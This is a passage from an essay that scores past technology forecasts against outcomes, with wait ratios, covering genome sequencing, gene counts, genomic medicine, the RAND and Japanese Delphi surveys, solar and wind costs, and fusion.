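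The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) reported that a skilled worker could finish at most 100,000 bases a year. The longest continuous stretch of human DNA that anyone had sequenced was 150,000 bases, and the genome was 20,000 times longer. The council therefore advised against large-scale sequencing at first. It proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years, divided into three five-year periods, with technology improving fivefold from each period to the next.

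| Forecast | Made in | Forecast date | Achieved | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore: whole genome in 100 years | Mid-1980s | About 2085 | 2003 | 0.2 |
| Department of Energy: one human chromosome | 1987 | End of 1995 | December 1999 | 1.5 |
| National Research Council: whole genome | 1988 | 2003 | 2003 | 1.0 |
| Project leaders: whole genome | 1990 | 2005 | 2003 | 0.8 |

The project's leaders announced a working draft covering about 90% of the genome in June 2000 and declared the sequence complete in April 2003. The two official forecasts for the whole genome were therefore accurate, or at most slightly pessimistic. The forecast for the first chromosome was too optimistic, even though the two government agencies involved had together spent roughly the expected $1 billion by 1995.

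Issues in Science and Technology points out that Baltimore's estimate would have been about right if technology had stayed as it was in 1985. The National Research Council started from similar facts about the technology but included future improvements in its schedule, which probably explains most of the difference. The council was much more pessimistic about sequencing without a special project, which it said would take more than 20 years, "if ever". The government funded the project, so nobody can know whether that forecast, or Gilbert's 100 years, was too pessimistic.

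The 2003 sequence omitted about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that short readings could not put in order. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, using machines that read many thousands of bases at a time, published a gap-free sequence of every chromosome except the Y, which followed in 2023. If "the complete sequence" means one without gaps, the project leaders' 1990 forecast has a wait ratio of 2.1 instead of 0.8, which makes it very optimistic instead of slightly pessimistic. The 2003 date is fairer to them because they had set out to produce a sequence that researchers could use, but the forecasts could have been clearer about this.

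The total cost was close to the council's figure too. Ledbetter and Utz, in *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*, put the worldwide cost at roughly $3 billion. That sum also covered maps, better machines and the genomes of other species, while Gilbert's 1986 estimate of $3 billion was for human sequencing alone. The draft sequence cost about $300 million.

### The thousand-dollar genome

The National Human Genome Research Institute has long tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* reproduces the figures, which fall from $95 million per genome in 2001 to around $500 in 2022.

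| Date | Cost of a human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2004 | $18.5 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $340,000 |
| October 2009 | $70,000 |
| October 2014 | $5,700 |
| August 2019 | $940 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

In 2004 the institute began funding new technology, aiming for a $100,000 genome in five years and a $1,000 genome in ten. It reached the first goal on time. By its own accounts, it reached the second only in 2019, a wait ratio of 1.5. But in January 2014 the manufacturer Illumina announced a $1,000 genome for customers who bought at least ten of its new machines, for about $10 million in total. By that definition, the $1,000 genome arrived slightly early.

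The goal was far more ambitious than the existing trend. Between 2001 and 2004 the cost of sequencing a genome had halved about every 16 months. At that pace it would still have been about $90,000 in late 2014. The actual cost was one-sixteenth of that, but nearly six times the goal. A forecast based on the trend would therefore have been much too pessimistic, while the institute's was somewhat too optimistic. Like the chip roadmaps, though, the institute's figure was a target as well as a forecast.

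Most of the unexpected fall in sequencing costs came within about two years. From late 2007, the sequencing centres switched to machines that read millions of short fragments at once, and the cost fell twentyfold in a year. Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?*, written ten years after the draft human genome, lists fast sequencing among the advances people had not expected.

After sequencing costs fell, experts were too optimistic. Francis Collins, who had led the National Human Genome Research Institute from 1993 to 2008 and knew its figures well, predicted in *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) that a genome would cost less than $1,000 within three to five years. He was right by Illumina's price, but by the institute's measure it took more than nine years, about twice the upper end of his range.

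Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the institute collected these figures to manage its own programmes, and that the famous graph greatly simplifies how the technology developed. The figures leave out much of the work of interpreting a genome, which has not become cheaper nearly as fast. Manufacturers announce even lower prices, now often about $100 or less (Ultima Genomics advertised an $80 genome in 2025), but these mostly cover the materials used in a run on a very busy machine.

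### The number of human genes

Geneticists also had to guess at facts that effort could not change. The most basic was the number of human genes, the stretches of DNA that carry the instructions for proteins. The Department of Energy's panel wrote in 1987 that estimates ranged from 20,000 to 200,000. The National Research Council used a rough figure of 100,000 the next year, and in 1992 the director of the National Institutes of Health told Congress that the number was well over 100,000.

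In May 2000, with the draft genome nearly ready, the British researcher Ewan Birney opened a betting book called GeneSweep on the number of human genes at a Cold Spring Harbor meeting. Foresight Institute's *Gene scientists bet on size of human genome* reports that the first 228 bets averaged 62,598 and ranged from 27,462 to 200,000. More than 460 people had taken part by the time the contest closed in 2003.

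The official count at that point was 24,847, and later work has lowered it to about 20,000. Lee Rowen, who sequenced DNA at an institute in Seattle, won with a bet of 25,947. According to the Progress Educational Trust, she was one of only a few entrants to bet below 30,000. Her bet was still too high, as were all of the first 228 bets.

The bettors' average guess was two and a half times the 2003 count. If their errors had been independent, some would have guessed too low and the average would have been close to the truth, but so many of them had reasoned from the same premise. Birney recalls that a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, was already known to have about 20,000 genes, and most people felt that a human being must need many more.

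Hugues Roest-Crollius, a French geneticist, had better evidence. He had compared the human genome with that of a pufferfish, counted the matching stretches, and divided by the number of matches in a typical known gene, which gave him about 30,000 genes. Birney's reaction to his talk was "This guy's mad!" John Quackenbush, an American geneticist, used other data and bet on 118,253, and the two men published their conflicting estimates in the same issue of a journal. Rowen chose her low number because, after a long time sequencing one enormous gene, she suspected that genes were larger on average than people thought, which left room for fewer of them.

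Some leading researchers did move towards the lower numbers. Walgate reports in *How many human genes?* that in June 2000 Richard Durbin of Britain's Sanger Centre gave a count of 38,000 confirmed genes and a computer estimate of 115,000 in all. Durbin said he expected the true number to be closer to 38,000.

The GeneSweep guesses were too high, but this was neither optimistic nor pessimistic because a gene count is not an advance. They do show how little evidence agreement among many experts can add. A survey of 460 researchers about a future date could be wrong in the same way, and its small sampling error would not reveal the mistake.

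### Collins's forecasts for medicine

As the sequence neared completion, Collins made several sets of predictions for specific years about its use in medicine. In a 1999 lecture, he imagined a 23-year-old smoker visiting a doctor in 2010. Genetic tests would reveal the man's risks of heart disease and several cancers, and the lung cancer result would motivate him to stop smoking. In 2000, Collins listed six broader predictions for 2010, which he reprinted word for word ten years later. Collins and McKusick published further forecasts for 2010 and 2020 in a medical journal in 2001, and Collins and colleagues adapted them for a wider audience.

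The first six rows of the table are the list from 2000, and the rest come from the adapted article.

| Forecast | For | What had happened by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Tests for many more, mostly conditions caused by one gene | Right |
| Ways to reduce the risk of several of them | 2010 | For example, frequent colonoscopies for people with inherited colon cancer risk | Right |
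| Many family doctors begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Little change in ordinary practice | Mostly wrong |
| Genetic testing of embryos widely available, and its limits fiercely debated | 2010 | Many fertility clinics in rich countries offered it, amid debate | Right |
| A US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | A 2008 law covered health insurance and employment, but not life insurance | Mostly right |
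| Unequal access to genetic medicine | 2010 | Access was very unequal | Right |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions | 2010 | Companies sold them, but they predicted poorly | Mostly wrong |
| Genetic prediction of drug response standard for many drugs | 2020 | Routine for a small number, many of them cancer drugs | Mostly wrong |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure, mental illness and many other conditions | 2020 | Successes for cholesterol and cystic fibrosis, but little for the three diseases named | Mostly wrong |
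| Every tumour analysed genetically and treated accordingly | 2020 | Common for some advanced cancers in rich countries | Wrong |

Collins judged in 2010 that all six of his predictions from 2000 had come true, "with some caveats". That is a generous assessment of his prediction about family doctors, since he also wrote that the Human Genome Project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. The other five did come true, but some required little change. Tests for inherited breast and colon cancer risk already existed when he made the list, and unequal access to new medicine was very likely.

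His critics reached the opposite conclusion largely because they assessed different forecasts. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true* focuses on the 1999 lecture, in which he predicted that genetic knowledge would transform medical care by 2010 and change the behaviour of people at risk. The critics are right about the lecture. Trials have since found that telling people their genetic risks has little or no effect on whether they smoke, what they eat or how much they exercise.

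The tests were also less informative than Collins had expected. *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* (Wade, 2010) describes a study of 101 genetic variants that earlier research had linked to heart disease. Among 19,000 women followed for twelve years, the variants did not help predict who would develop the disease, and asking about family history worked better.

Collins answered such disappointments with what he called the First Law of Technology, which is Amara's law under another name. The law could turn out to be true of genetics, but forecasters can use it to excuse any missed forecast until the long term arrives. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Why Sequencing the Human Genome Failed to Produce Big Breakthroughs in Disease* quotes him suggesting in 2000 that medicine might be transformed in another 15 or 20 years. By 2010, according to HealthDay's *Human genome turns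 10*, he thought most of the revolution was still 10 to 20 years away, so the expected date had moved from 2015–2020 to 2020–2030.

The forecasts for 2020 did worse than those for 2010, whereas pessimism about the distant future would have produced the opposite result. Censoring can't explain this, because both dates have passed and every forecast counts. But the forecasts for 2020 were also much bolder, and more cautious ones might have done as well as those for 2010. The forecasts also came from one man and his co-authors, so they are better evidence about a leading advocate of genomics than about geneticists in general.

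Some of the medical optimism was justified. Collins and colleagues expected researchers to begin finding genes for some of the most common illnesses within five to seven years, and large studies comparing the DNA of sick and healthy people did so between 2005 and 2007. The group also described an experimental leukaemia drug, STI-571, which blocks the protein made by a single abnormal gene. American regulators approved it in 2001 under the name imatinib, and it turned a usually fatal cancer into one that most patients live with for many years.

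### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by adding or altering genes in a patient's cells. The first approved trial began in September 1990, within weeks of the official start of the Human Genome Project. Doctors at the National Institutes of Health took immune cells from Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old girl with a severe inherited immune deficiency. They added a working copy of the faulty gene and returned the cells to her blood. She did well, but she was also taking a drug that supplied the enzyme she lacked, so it was hard to tell how much the new gene had helped.

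Over the next decade, researchers ran many trials, with few benefits. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old volunteer, died from a reaction to the virus that carried the gene into his body. French doctors then reported the first clear success, in boys with another immune deficiency, but five of the twenty boys treated in Paris and London later developed leukaemia because the added DNA had switched on cancer-causing genes. By the time Collins and colleagues wrote their article, they were cautious about gene therapy, giving no date and saying only that researchers needed safer and more effective ways to deliver genes.

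China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, on evidence that many foreign scientists found weak. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, but almost nobody bought it and the manufacturer withdrew it five years later. A treatment for DeSilva's disease won European approval in 2016, 26 years after her trial. The United States approved its first gene therapies in 2017, for leukaemia and an inherited form of blindness.

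Gene therapy for sickle cell disease took longer still. Scientists had known since 1949 that an abnormal form of haemoglobin causes the disease, and Cook-Deegan observed around 1990 that this knowledge had not yet led to gene therapy. British and American regulators approved the first such treatments in late 2023, including one that edits the patient's own DNA. The one-time treatments cost $2 million or more in the United States, so most people with the disease, many of whom live in Africa, have not received them.

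Gene therapy took a long time to go from a first trial to an approved treatment, but these dates alone don't show that researchers were optimistic. Showing that would require dated forecasts from gene therapists in 1990, not just evidence of their enthusiasm for a new treatment.

### Measurement and medical use

There is better evidence that geneticists are optimistic about medical use than that they are pessimistic about measurement. Collins's bolder medical forecasts were clearly too optimistic. On sequencing, some individual scientists were far too pessimistic in the 1980s, but the official panels were about right on the whole genome and too optimistic about the first chromosome. Sequencing costs fell much faster after 2007 than the earlier trend implied, but the institute had assumed an even steeper fall by 2014 when it set its ten-year goal.

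Salesmanship probably explains some of the medical optimism, since Collins led a project that depended on public money. But the officials and scientists who planned the sequencing also wanted money for it, and their main forecasts held up, so the two tasks must also have differed in some way.

Sequencing was mostly an engineering problem, and a laboratory could find out within weeks whether a new machine was faster or cheaper. The existing method could also be improved further than people expected, as optical lithography could. The National Research Council had thought the size of the task justified a serious search for fundamentally different technologies, but the project finished with an automated version of the method from the 1970s. Competition from Celera also helped. The geneticist Craig Venter and his backers founded the company in 1998 to sequence the genome before the public project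 did. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the sequence would probably have come later without Celera, and many years later without the new automated machines Applied Biosystems had developed.

Later costs fit this explanation. Illumina dominated the market for most of the 2010s, and between late 2015 and 2022 the institute's cost per genome fell by only a little more than half. Prices began to drop quickly again when new rivals entered the market and some of Illumina's main patents expired.

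In medicine, the biology was harder than expected. Collins and colleagues wrote that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to contribute to diabetes. By 2024 geneticists had linked more than 600 places in the genome to its most common form, nearly all with tiny effects. A drug aimed at any one of them would usually do little, and a test has to combine many of them to predict much. Imatinib, by contrast, worked so well because its target was the main cause of the disease it treats. Biology also delayed the sequencing, but only of repetitive DNA, which took until 2022 to finish.

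Developing a treatment also takes more steps than sequencing a genome. Researchers must find a target, design a drug, get it to the right cells and show that it is safe and effective. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. Even after approval, doctors have to learn to use the treatment and someone has to pay for it, and some of what Collins predicted was feasible but not widely adopted. Cheap sequencing speeds up the search for targets but not the later stages. For example, a trial of whether genetic testing prevents heart attacks still has to run until some participants have had one.

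## Large collections of technology forecasts

Experts look too cautious when judged by famous successes such as chips and DNA sequencing, but too optimistic when judged by moon bases. Scoring a complete list of old forecasts reduces this selection bias, because forgotten forecasts count as much as memorable ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Futurism's Track Record* also advised choosing predictions systematically, because otherwise attention goes to the people who were right and those who were spectacularly wrong.

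Even a complete list of forecasts omits advances its makers didn't think of, and most lists give only a year by which each advance is expected. If an advance comes 25 years early, the scorer records a success, and if it hasn't come by that year, the forecast was too optimistic. A success rate can therefore reveal optimism but hardly ever pessimism. To detect pessimism, a scorer needs to know both when people expected an advance and when it came.

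The judges also know what happened, which makes it tempting to read a vague forecast as a description of it. The programmer Dan Luu quotes a claim that 115 of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and another 12 "essentially correct", for an accuracy of 86%. When Luu scored Kurzweil's predictions himself, he got about 7%. Some scorers grade forecasts before the deadline. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) graded 107 forecasts for 2025 on a scale that included "coming soon".

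### The RAND study of 1964

The RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US military, ran one of the first large forecasting exercises. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) questioned 82 people, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, in six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers. They gave each panel four questionnaires, about two months apart, and asked people with unusual answers for their reasons.

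The table shows some of the forecasts whose outcomes are easiest to check. The dates are the panels' median forecasts, except those for the moon base and the Mars landing, which come from Gordon and Helmer's summaries of what the world would look like in 1984 and 2000.

| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 | 1.3 |
| Permanent base on the moon | By 1984 | Not yet | Over 3.0 |
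| Fusion power | 1986 | Not yet | Over 2.8 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Mid-2020s at the earliest | At least 2.3 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | Not yet | Over 2.3 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not yet | Over 2.0 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | About 2000 | 1.0 |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | Not yet | Over 1.7 |

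Most of these forecasts were far too optimistic. The forecast for altering genes was very accurate, if the first clear success of gene therapy counts. At least one forecast was pessimistic. Newspapers printed at home appear only in the study's picture of 2100, but by the mid-1990s people could read newspapers on the web and print them. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective published by RAND itself, Bauman (2020) also counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the successes. But the contraceptive pill was already on sale in 1964, and the translation forecast was several decades too early if it meant reliable translation.

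The wait ratios appear to fall as the horizon grows only because a forecast for 2000 has had less time to be late than one for 1984. The table therefore can't be used to judge whether the panels were proportionally less optimistic about distant advances.

Gordon and Helmer found that disagreement among panelists grew steadily the further away an event was expected to be. If the median answer was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ranged on average from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years away. For an event expected in 2000, that range is 1988 to 2024. They also asked some panels when they would be 90% confident that an event had happened, and the typical answer was 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. By that rule, someone who expected fusion power in 1986 would have been 90% confident that it would arrive by about 2004.

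The rounds made the experts agree more but did not necessarily make them more accurate. On repeated questions, the spread of answers shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. When Gordon and Helmer asked about the IQ test in the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. They then explained in more detail what the machine had to do, and the range narrowed to between 1984 and 2000, which excluded the right answer. Japanese researchers later tested the effect of repetition on a much larger survey. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that it made the expected date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics, which suggests that a second round can also make a group more cautious.

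The population panel made a different kind of error by expecting growth to slow. It forecast a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100, but the actual population was 6.1 billion in 2000 and passed 8 billion in 2022. As with the gene count, this error was neither optimistic nor pessimistic. But the forecast was well below a simple extension of past growth, so the panel made the same mistake as chip engineers who kept expecting a fast trend to slow.

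Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their study's questions were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for the exact date of developments that were bound to be gradual. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling describes asking the contributors to another early Delphi study, from 1969, to review their forecasts. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

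### Japan's national surveys

Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, the longest record of any country. The early surveys asked between 1,000 and 2,500 experts about hundreds of possible advances, up to thirty years ahead. Panels of experts later judged whether each advance had been realised fully, partly or not at all. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) reports these judgements, made roughly twenty years after each of the first five surveys, in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

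| Survey | Judged in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Japanese officials usually quote a success rate of about 70%, which counts partly realised topics as successes. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) checked 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s and again found a rate of about 70%. This rate is weak evidence on whether the experts were too optimistic, because so much of it comes from the partly realised topics.

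A rough calculation shows that whether the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on how partly realised topics are counted. Yokoo (2011) writes in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that the expected dates were normally 15 to 20 years away. If those dates were fair medians, about half the topics should have been realised by the time of the check. In every survey, the experts were much too optimistic if only fully realised topics count, and too pessimistic if all the partly realised ones count as well. They were about right only if between half and two-thirds of the partly realised topics count.

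The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10%, but the experts didn't necessarily get worse. The institute points out that later surveys asked more often about scientific explanations and the spread of a technology through society, and that judges tend to call widespread use "partly realised". But the change in the questions seems too small to explain the whole decline, because topics about widespread use rose only from 19% to 27% of the total, and those about scientific explanation from 1% to 6%.

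Differences in scoring may also have contributed. According to *The 5th Technology Forecast* by NISTEP, the government institute that now runs the surveys, the first check covered only 530 of the 644 topics from 1971. It apparently left out topics forecast for after 1991 unless they had already come true. If none of the missing 114 had been even partly realised, the proportion at least partly realised would be 53% instead of 64%.

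The government's panels decided not to compare expected years with actual ones, because it was often hard to say when something had happened, but they did look for early arrivals. Yokoo found that between 20% and 30% of topics expected after the date of the check had already come true, at least in part. Some early arrivals are normal, so this does not necessarily show pessimism. If the spread of answers in the RAND study is a fair guide to the real uncertainty, about a quarter of the events expected in 25 years should happen within 17.

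Early arrivals were far more common in some fields than in others. In the 1992 survey, the experts expected 46 life science topics to arrive after 2010, and the judges decided that 29 of them had arrived by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two did. Yokoo suspects that people assume biology must take a long time, and that Delphi studies are bad at predicting sudden breakthroughs because they report the middle opinion. In the survey published in 1997, for example, the experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep just after the experts had answered.

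Some of the judgements were generous, however. Yokoo lists thirteen topics that came more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine. The judges rated all thirteen as only partly realised, so none would be on the list if they had required full success. One was the practical use of gene therapy for many inherited diseases, expected in 2016, although in 2009 neither Europe nor the United States had yet approved a gene therapy for any disease. Another was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process.

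Treatments usually came later than expected. In 1977 the experts expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In 1982 they said 1999 or 2003, depending on the panel, in 1987 they said 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 they said 2007 or 2011. In the survey published in 2010, experts expected such a drug to be developed in 2023 and in general use in 2032. In 1992 the experts also expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. As with the human genome, laboratory techniques seem to have been easier to develop than medicines.

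About 30% of the failed topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys failed because something better came along. The experts expected widespread car navigation using optical gyroscopes by 2004, but drivers got satellite navigation instead. They also expected an international digital telephone network by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. These topics count as failures in the official scoring even though users got what they wanted, which makes the experts look more optimistic about progress in general than they were.

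Britain ran a Delphi survey in the mid-1990s, partly modelled on Japan's. Brandes (2009) later assessed the experts' estimates in *The UK technology foresight programme*. Here too, the main error seems to have been optimism.

### Lists scored by independent judges

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. It included pocket telephones and home computers, along with human hibernation and artificial moons to light up the night. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges decide which of the innovations had happened by 2000. About 45% had, according to the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

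Kahn and Wiener had written that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 cases out of a hundred. Coefficient Giving notes that if they meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations, they were extremely overconfident. On a kinder reading, they thought each of those innovations had a good chance, say 80%. They would then have expected at least 72 to happen, still far more than 45.

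Albright found that the judges marked about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. He attributed the difference to steady improvement in the underlying components. Kahn and Wiener did not have to foresee any particular invention in computing, as long as chips kept getting cheaper. The list can't show whether they were also too pessimistic about computers, because it gives every forecast the same deadline.

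In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared predicted dates with actual ones for forecasts from many sources. Of nine possible influences on accuracy, including the technology, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on numerical trends were better at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Longer-range forecasts were less accurate, but forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

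This is important evidence against a general tendency to pessimism about distant advances. If anything, the average error understates the optimism, because it leaves out forecasts of things that still haven't happened. A 1970 forecast of a moon base by 1990 is already off by 36 years, but it can't be included in the average until a base is built.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy concluded that such exercises provide little evidence about forecasts ten or more years ahead. The old forecasts were often too imprecise to score, and few included probabilities. They also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, so it was hard to know how difficult they had been. Difficulty matters because getting 80% of easy questions right may take less knowledge than getting 40% of hard ones right.

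Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's founders, was more positive in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). He had commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, score them and rate their difficulty. Excluding ambiguous cases, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right a little under half the time, and Robert Heinlein about a third. Karnofsky considered this less than brilliant, but good enough to suggest that thinking about the distant future isn't hopeless.

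Muehlhauser and Karnofsky were partly answering different questions. A planner might find a list of forecasts useful if half of them come true, even if nobody can say whether the forecaster would have beaten a simple rule. But Muehlhauser's point about difficulty still applies to the new scores, because it is hard to judge in 2022 how surprising pocket telephones would have seemed in 1964. Neither article settles whether forecasters expect advances too early or too late. Karnofsky's three subjects were also better known as writers than as researchers.

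### The cost of solar and wind power

Energy researchers have made forecasts about costs, which are much easier to score. The record starts with an overly optimistic forecast from 1977, when Japan's experts said that by 1995 a solar cell that turned more than 20% of sunlight into electricity would cost at most a thousandth of the 1977 price. By 1995, the price of solar panels had fallen only about tenfold.

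Thirty years later the error had reversed. For *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked 18 specialists about the future price of solar panels per watt of capacity. Only seven gave a better than even chance that any type of panel would cost $0.30 or less by 2030. Ordinary silicon panels reached that price in about 2019. The wait ratio for the other eleven specialists was therefore 0.5 or less.

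The models that climate researchers use to plan for the coming decades did even worse. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The actual rate was about 15%. After ten years, the average projected rate would leave the cost at 77% of its starting level, compared with 20% at the actual rate. Many of these models assumed minimum costs, and some actual costs soon fell below them.

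One way to do better is to use a simple rule. Wright's law holds that each doubling of the total amount ever produced cuts the cost of a product by the same percentage:

cost = *a* × (total production)^(−*b*)

Under this rule, the cost of solar panels falls roughly 20% with each doubling of capacity. The world's solar capacity grew about eighteenfold between 2010 and 2020, or a little over four doublings, which implies that costs fell to about 40% of their 2010 level. That estimate is much more accurate than the average projection, but still twice the actual cost. It also assumes that the forecaster knew how many panels people would buy.

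*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' estimates from earlier surveys with forecasts from simple statistical models, and checks both against the costs of several technologies in 2019. The models did better overall, but both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and markets changed the whole energy industry. If so, part of the experts' error was in predicting policy and markets rather than the technology itself. A solar engineer in 2008 might have understood the panels well without expecting Germany to subsidise so many of them, or Chinese manufacturers to build such large factories.

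Wind experts made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In 2015 Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 of them, who expected the cost of wind power to fall by 24–30% by 2030 and by 35–41% by 2050. They gave only a 10% chance of a fall of more than 40% by 2030. Five years later the group repeated the survey and reported the results in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021). The new forecasts of costs in 2050 were about half the old ones. Together, the two sets of figures imply that costs had fallen by between 35% and 55% by 2020. In about five years, costs had fallen roughly as far as the experts had expected them to fall in 35, and were close to or beyond the 40% drop they had thought unlikely by 2030.

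The 2020 survey could instead turn out to be too optimistic. Experts expected costs to keep falling from their new low level, but interest rates and material prices rose soon afterwards, and offshore wind farms became more expensive.

Energy experts are not always pessimistic, either. The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts made in 2022 were too optimistic, and so are most estimates for nuclear power stations. The builders of two American reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, expected to finish them by 2017 for about $14 billion. The second opened in 2024, and the total cost was over $30 billion.

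### Fusion

Nuclear fusion is the standard example of optimism. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that someone would find a way to control it within two decades. RAND's panel expected fusion power in 1986, and three-quarters of the answers were 2000 or earlier. No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to the public, so the wait ratio is already over 2.8 for the panel's forecast and, if Bhabha meant useful power, over 3.5 for his.

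Fusion researchers reply that their early dates assumed funding they never received. They have a good case for the best-known plan, published in 1976 by the US government's energy research agency. It projected a demonstration reactor by about 1990 with the most generous budget, by about 2005 with a moderate one, and never at the existing level of spending. Spending rose for a few years and then fell, and by the late 1980s it was below even the level at which the plan projected no reactor. Missing the early dates doesn't make the plan too optimistic, because the funding those dates required never came.

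The same defence doesn't work for Bhabha or the RAND panel, who made unconditional forecasts. Anyone who gives a single date is also forecasting the budget. Gordon and Helmer asked RAND's weapons panel how soon each weapon would be ready at the current level of effort, and how soon under a crash programme. For more than half the weapons, the members expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. When they had to give one date and guess for themselves whether there would be such a programme, the precision of their answers fell by about 30%.

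Some fusion projects were late even though they got their money. The National Ignition Facility, a large laser in California, opened in 2009 after the government had spent about $3.5 billion on it. Its scientists planned that by 2012 they would get more energy out of a fuel pellet than the laser put in. They succeeded in December 2022, a wait ratio of more than 4. In 2006 the countries behind ITER, an experimental reactor in France, expected to switch it on in 2016. They now expect to do so in 2034. ITER's delays have much to do with how the work is divided among its members, and a shortage of money is not the main cause.

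Fusion could also have taken this long even if the forecast was reasonable. Suppose the RAND panel had given fusion the same chance of success each year until it succeeded, with an even chance by 1986. The chance of having no fusion power by the end of 2026 would then be about 14%. The panel's answers imply more confidence than that, but one delayed technology isn't enough to show that physicists are optimists.

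### What separates early fields from late ones

| Subject | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|
| Size of chip features, 1990s | Pessimistic |
| Solar and wind costs, 2008 to 2020 | Pessimistic |
| Laboratory techniques in biology, 1990s | Somewhat pessimistic |
| Language models, 2021 to 2026 | Pessimistic |
| Solar costs, 1977 | Optimistic |
| Processor clock speeds, after 2001 | Optimistic |
| New medical treatments | Optimistic |
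| Space travel, fusion and nuclear power stations | Optimistic |

The length of the forecast doesn't explain this pattern. The wind experts were too pessimistic after five years, and the RAND panels were too optimistic after twenty or thirty. Insider knowledge doesn't explain it either, at least by itself, because nearly all the forecasters in the table were insiders.

The contrast between optical lithography and its successors may hold more widely, with experts underestimating technologies that already work and overestimating those that don't work yet. Solar panels and chips were already on sale and steadily improving, while nobody had built a fusion plant or a moon base. Similarly, in Japan's solar forecasts of 1987 and 1992, experts named amorphous silicon, then a promising new material, as the way to make large solar cells more than 20% efficient. It never reached that efficiency, and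 ordinary crystalline silicon took over the market. Nuclear power and AI don't fit the pattern. Nuclear power stations already worked but still cost more than expected, and researchers underestimated AI when they put its first solution to a famous mathematical problem decades away.

The speed of trial and error seems to explain more of the cases. A factory makes millions of solar panels and can try a small improvement every few weeks. A laboratory can train a new language model several times a year, and the team that produced Dolly made 277 attempts. A nuclear power station takes a decade to build, a crewed flight to Mars would take years to prepare, and researchers running a drug trial have to wait for patients to get better or worse. On this view, experts don't allow enough for the number of attempts in fast fields or for how much each failure sets back slow ones. Clock speed is an exception,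 because chip makers could experiment quickly but ran into a limit on power. The optimism about solar costs in 1977 is another exception.

It is easy to find a rule that fits a few known outcomes, so this one needs testing on forecasts that haven't resolved. It does fit the milestones that AI researchers dated in 2016, where writing, programming and mathematics came earlier than forecast and folding laundry is still late. A program can attempt a proof thousands of times a day, but a robot learns to fold laundry more slowly because it has to handle each shirt.

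## Researchers in a field compared with people outside it

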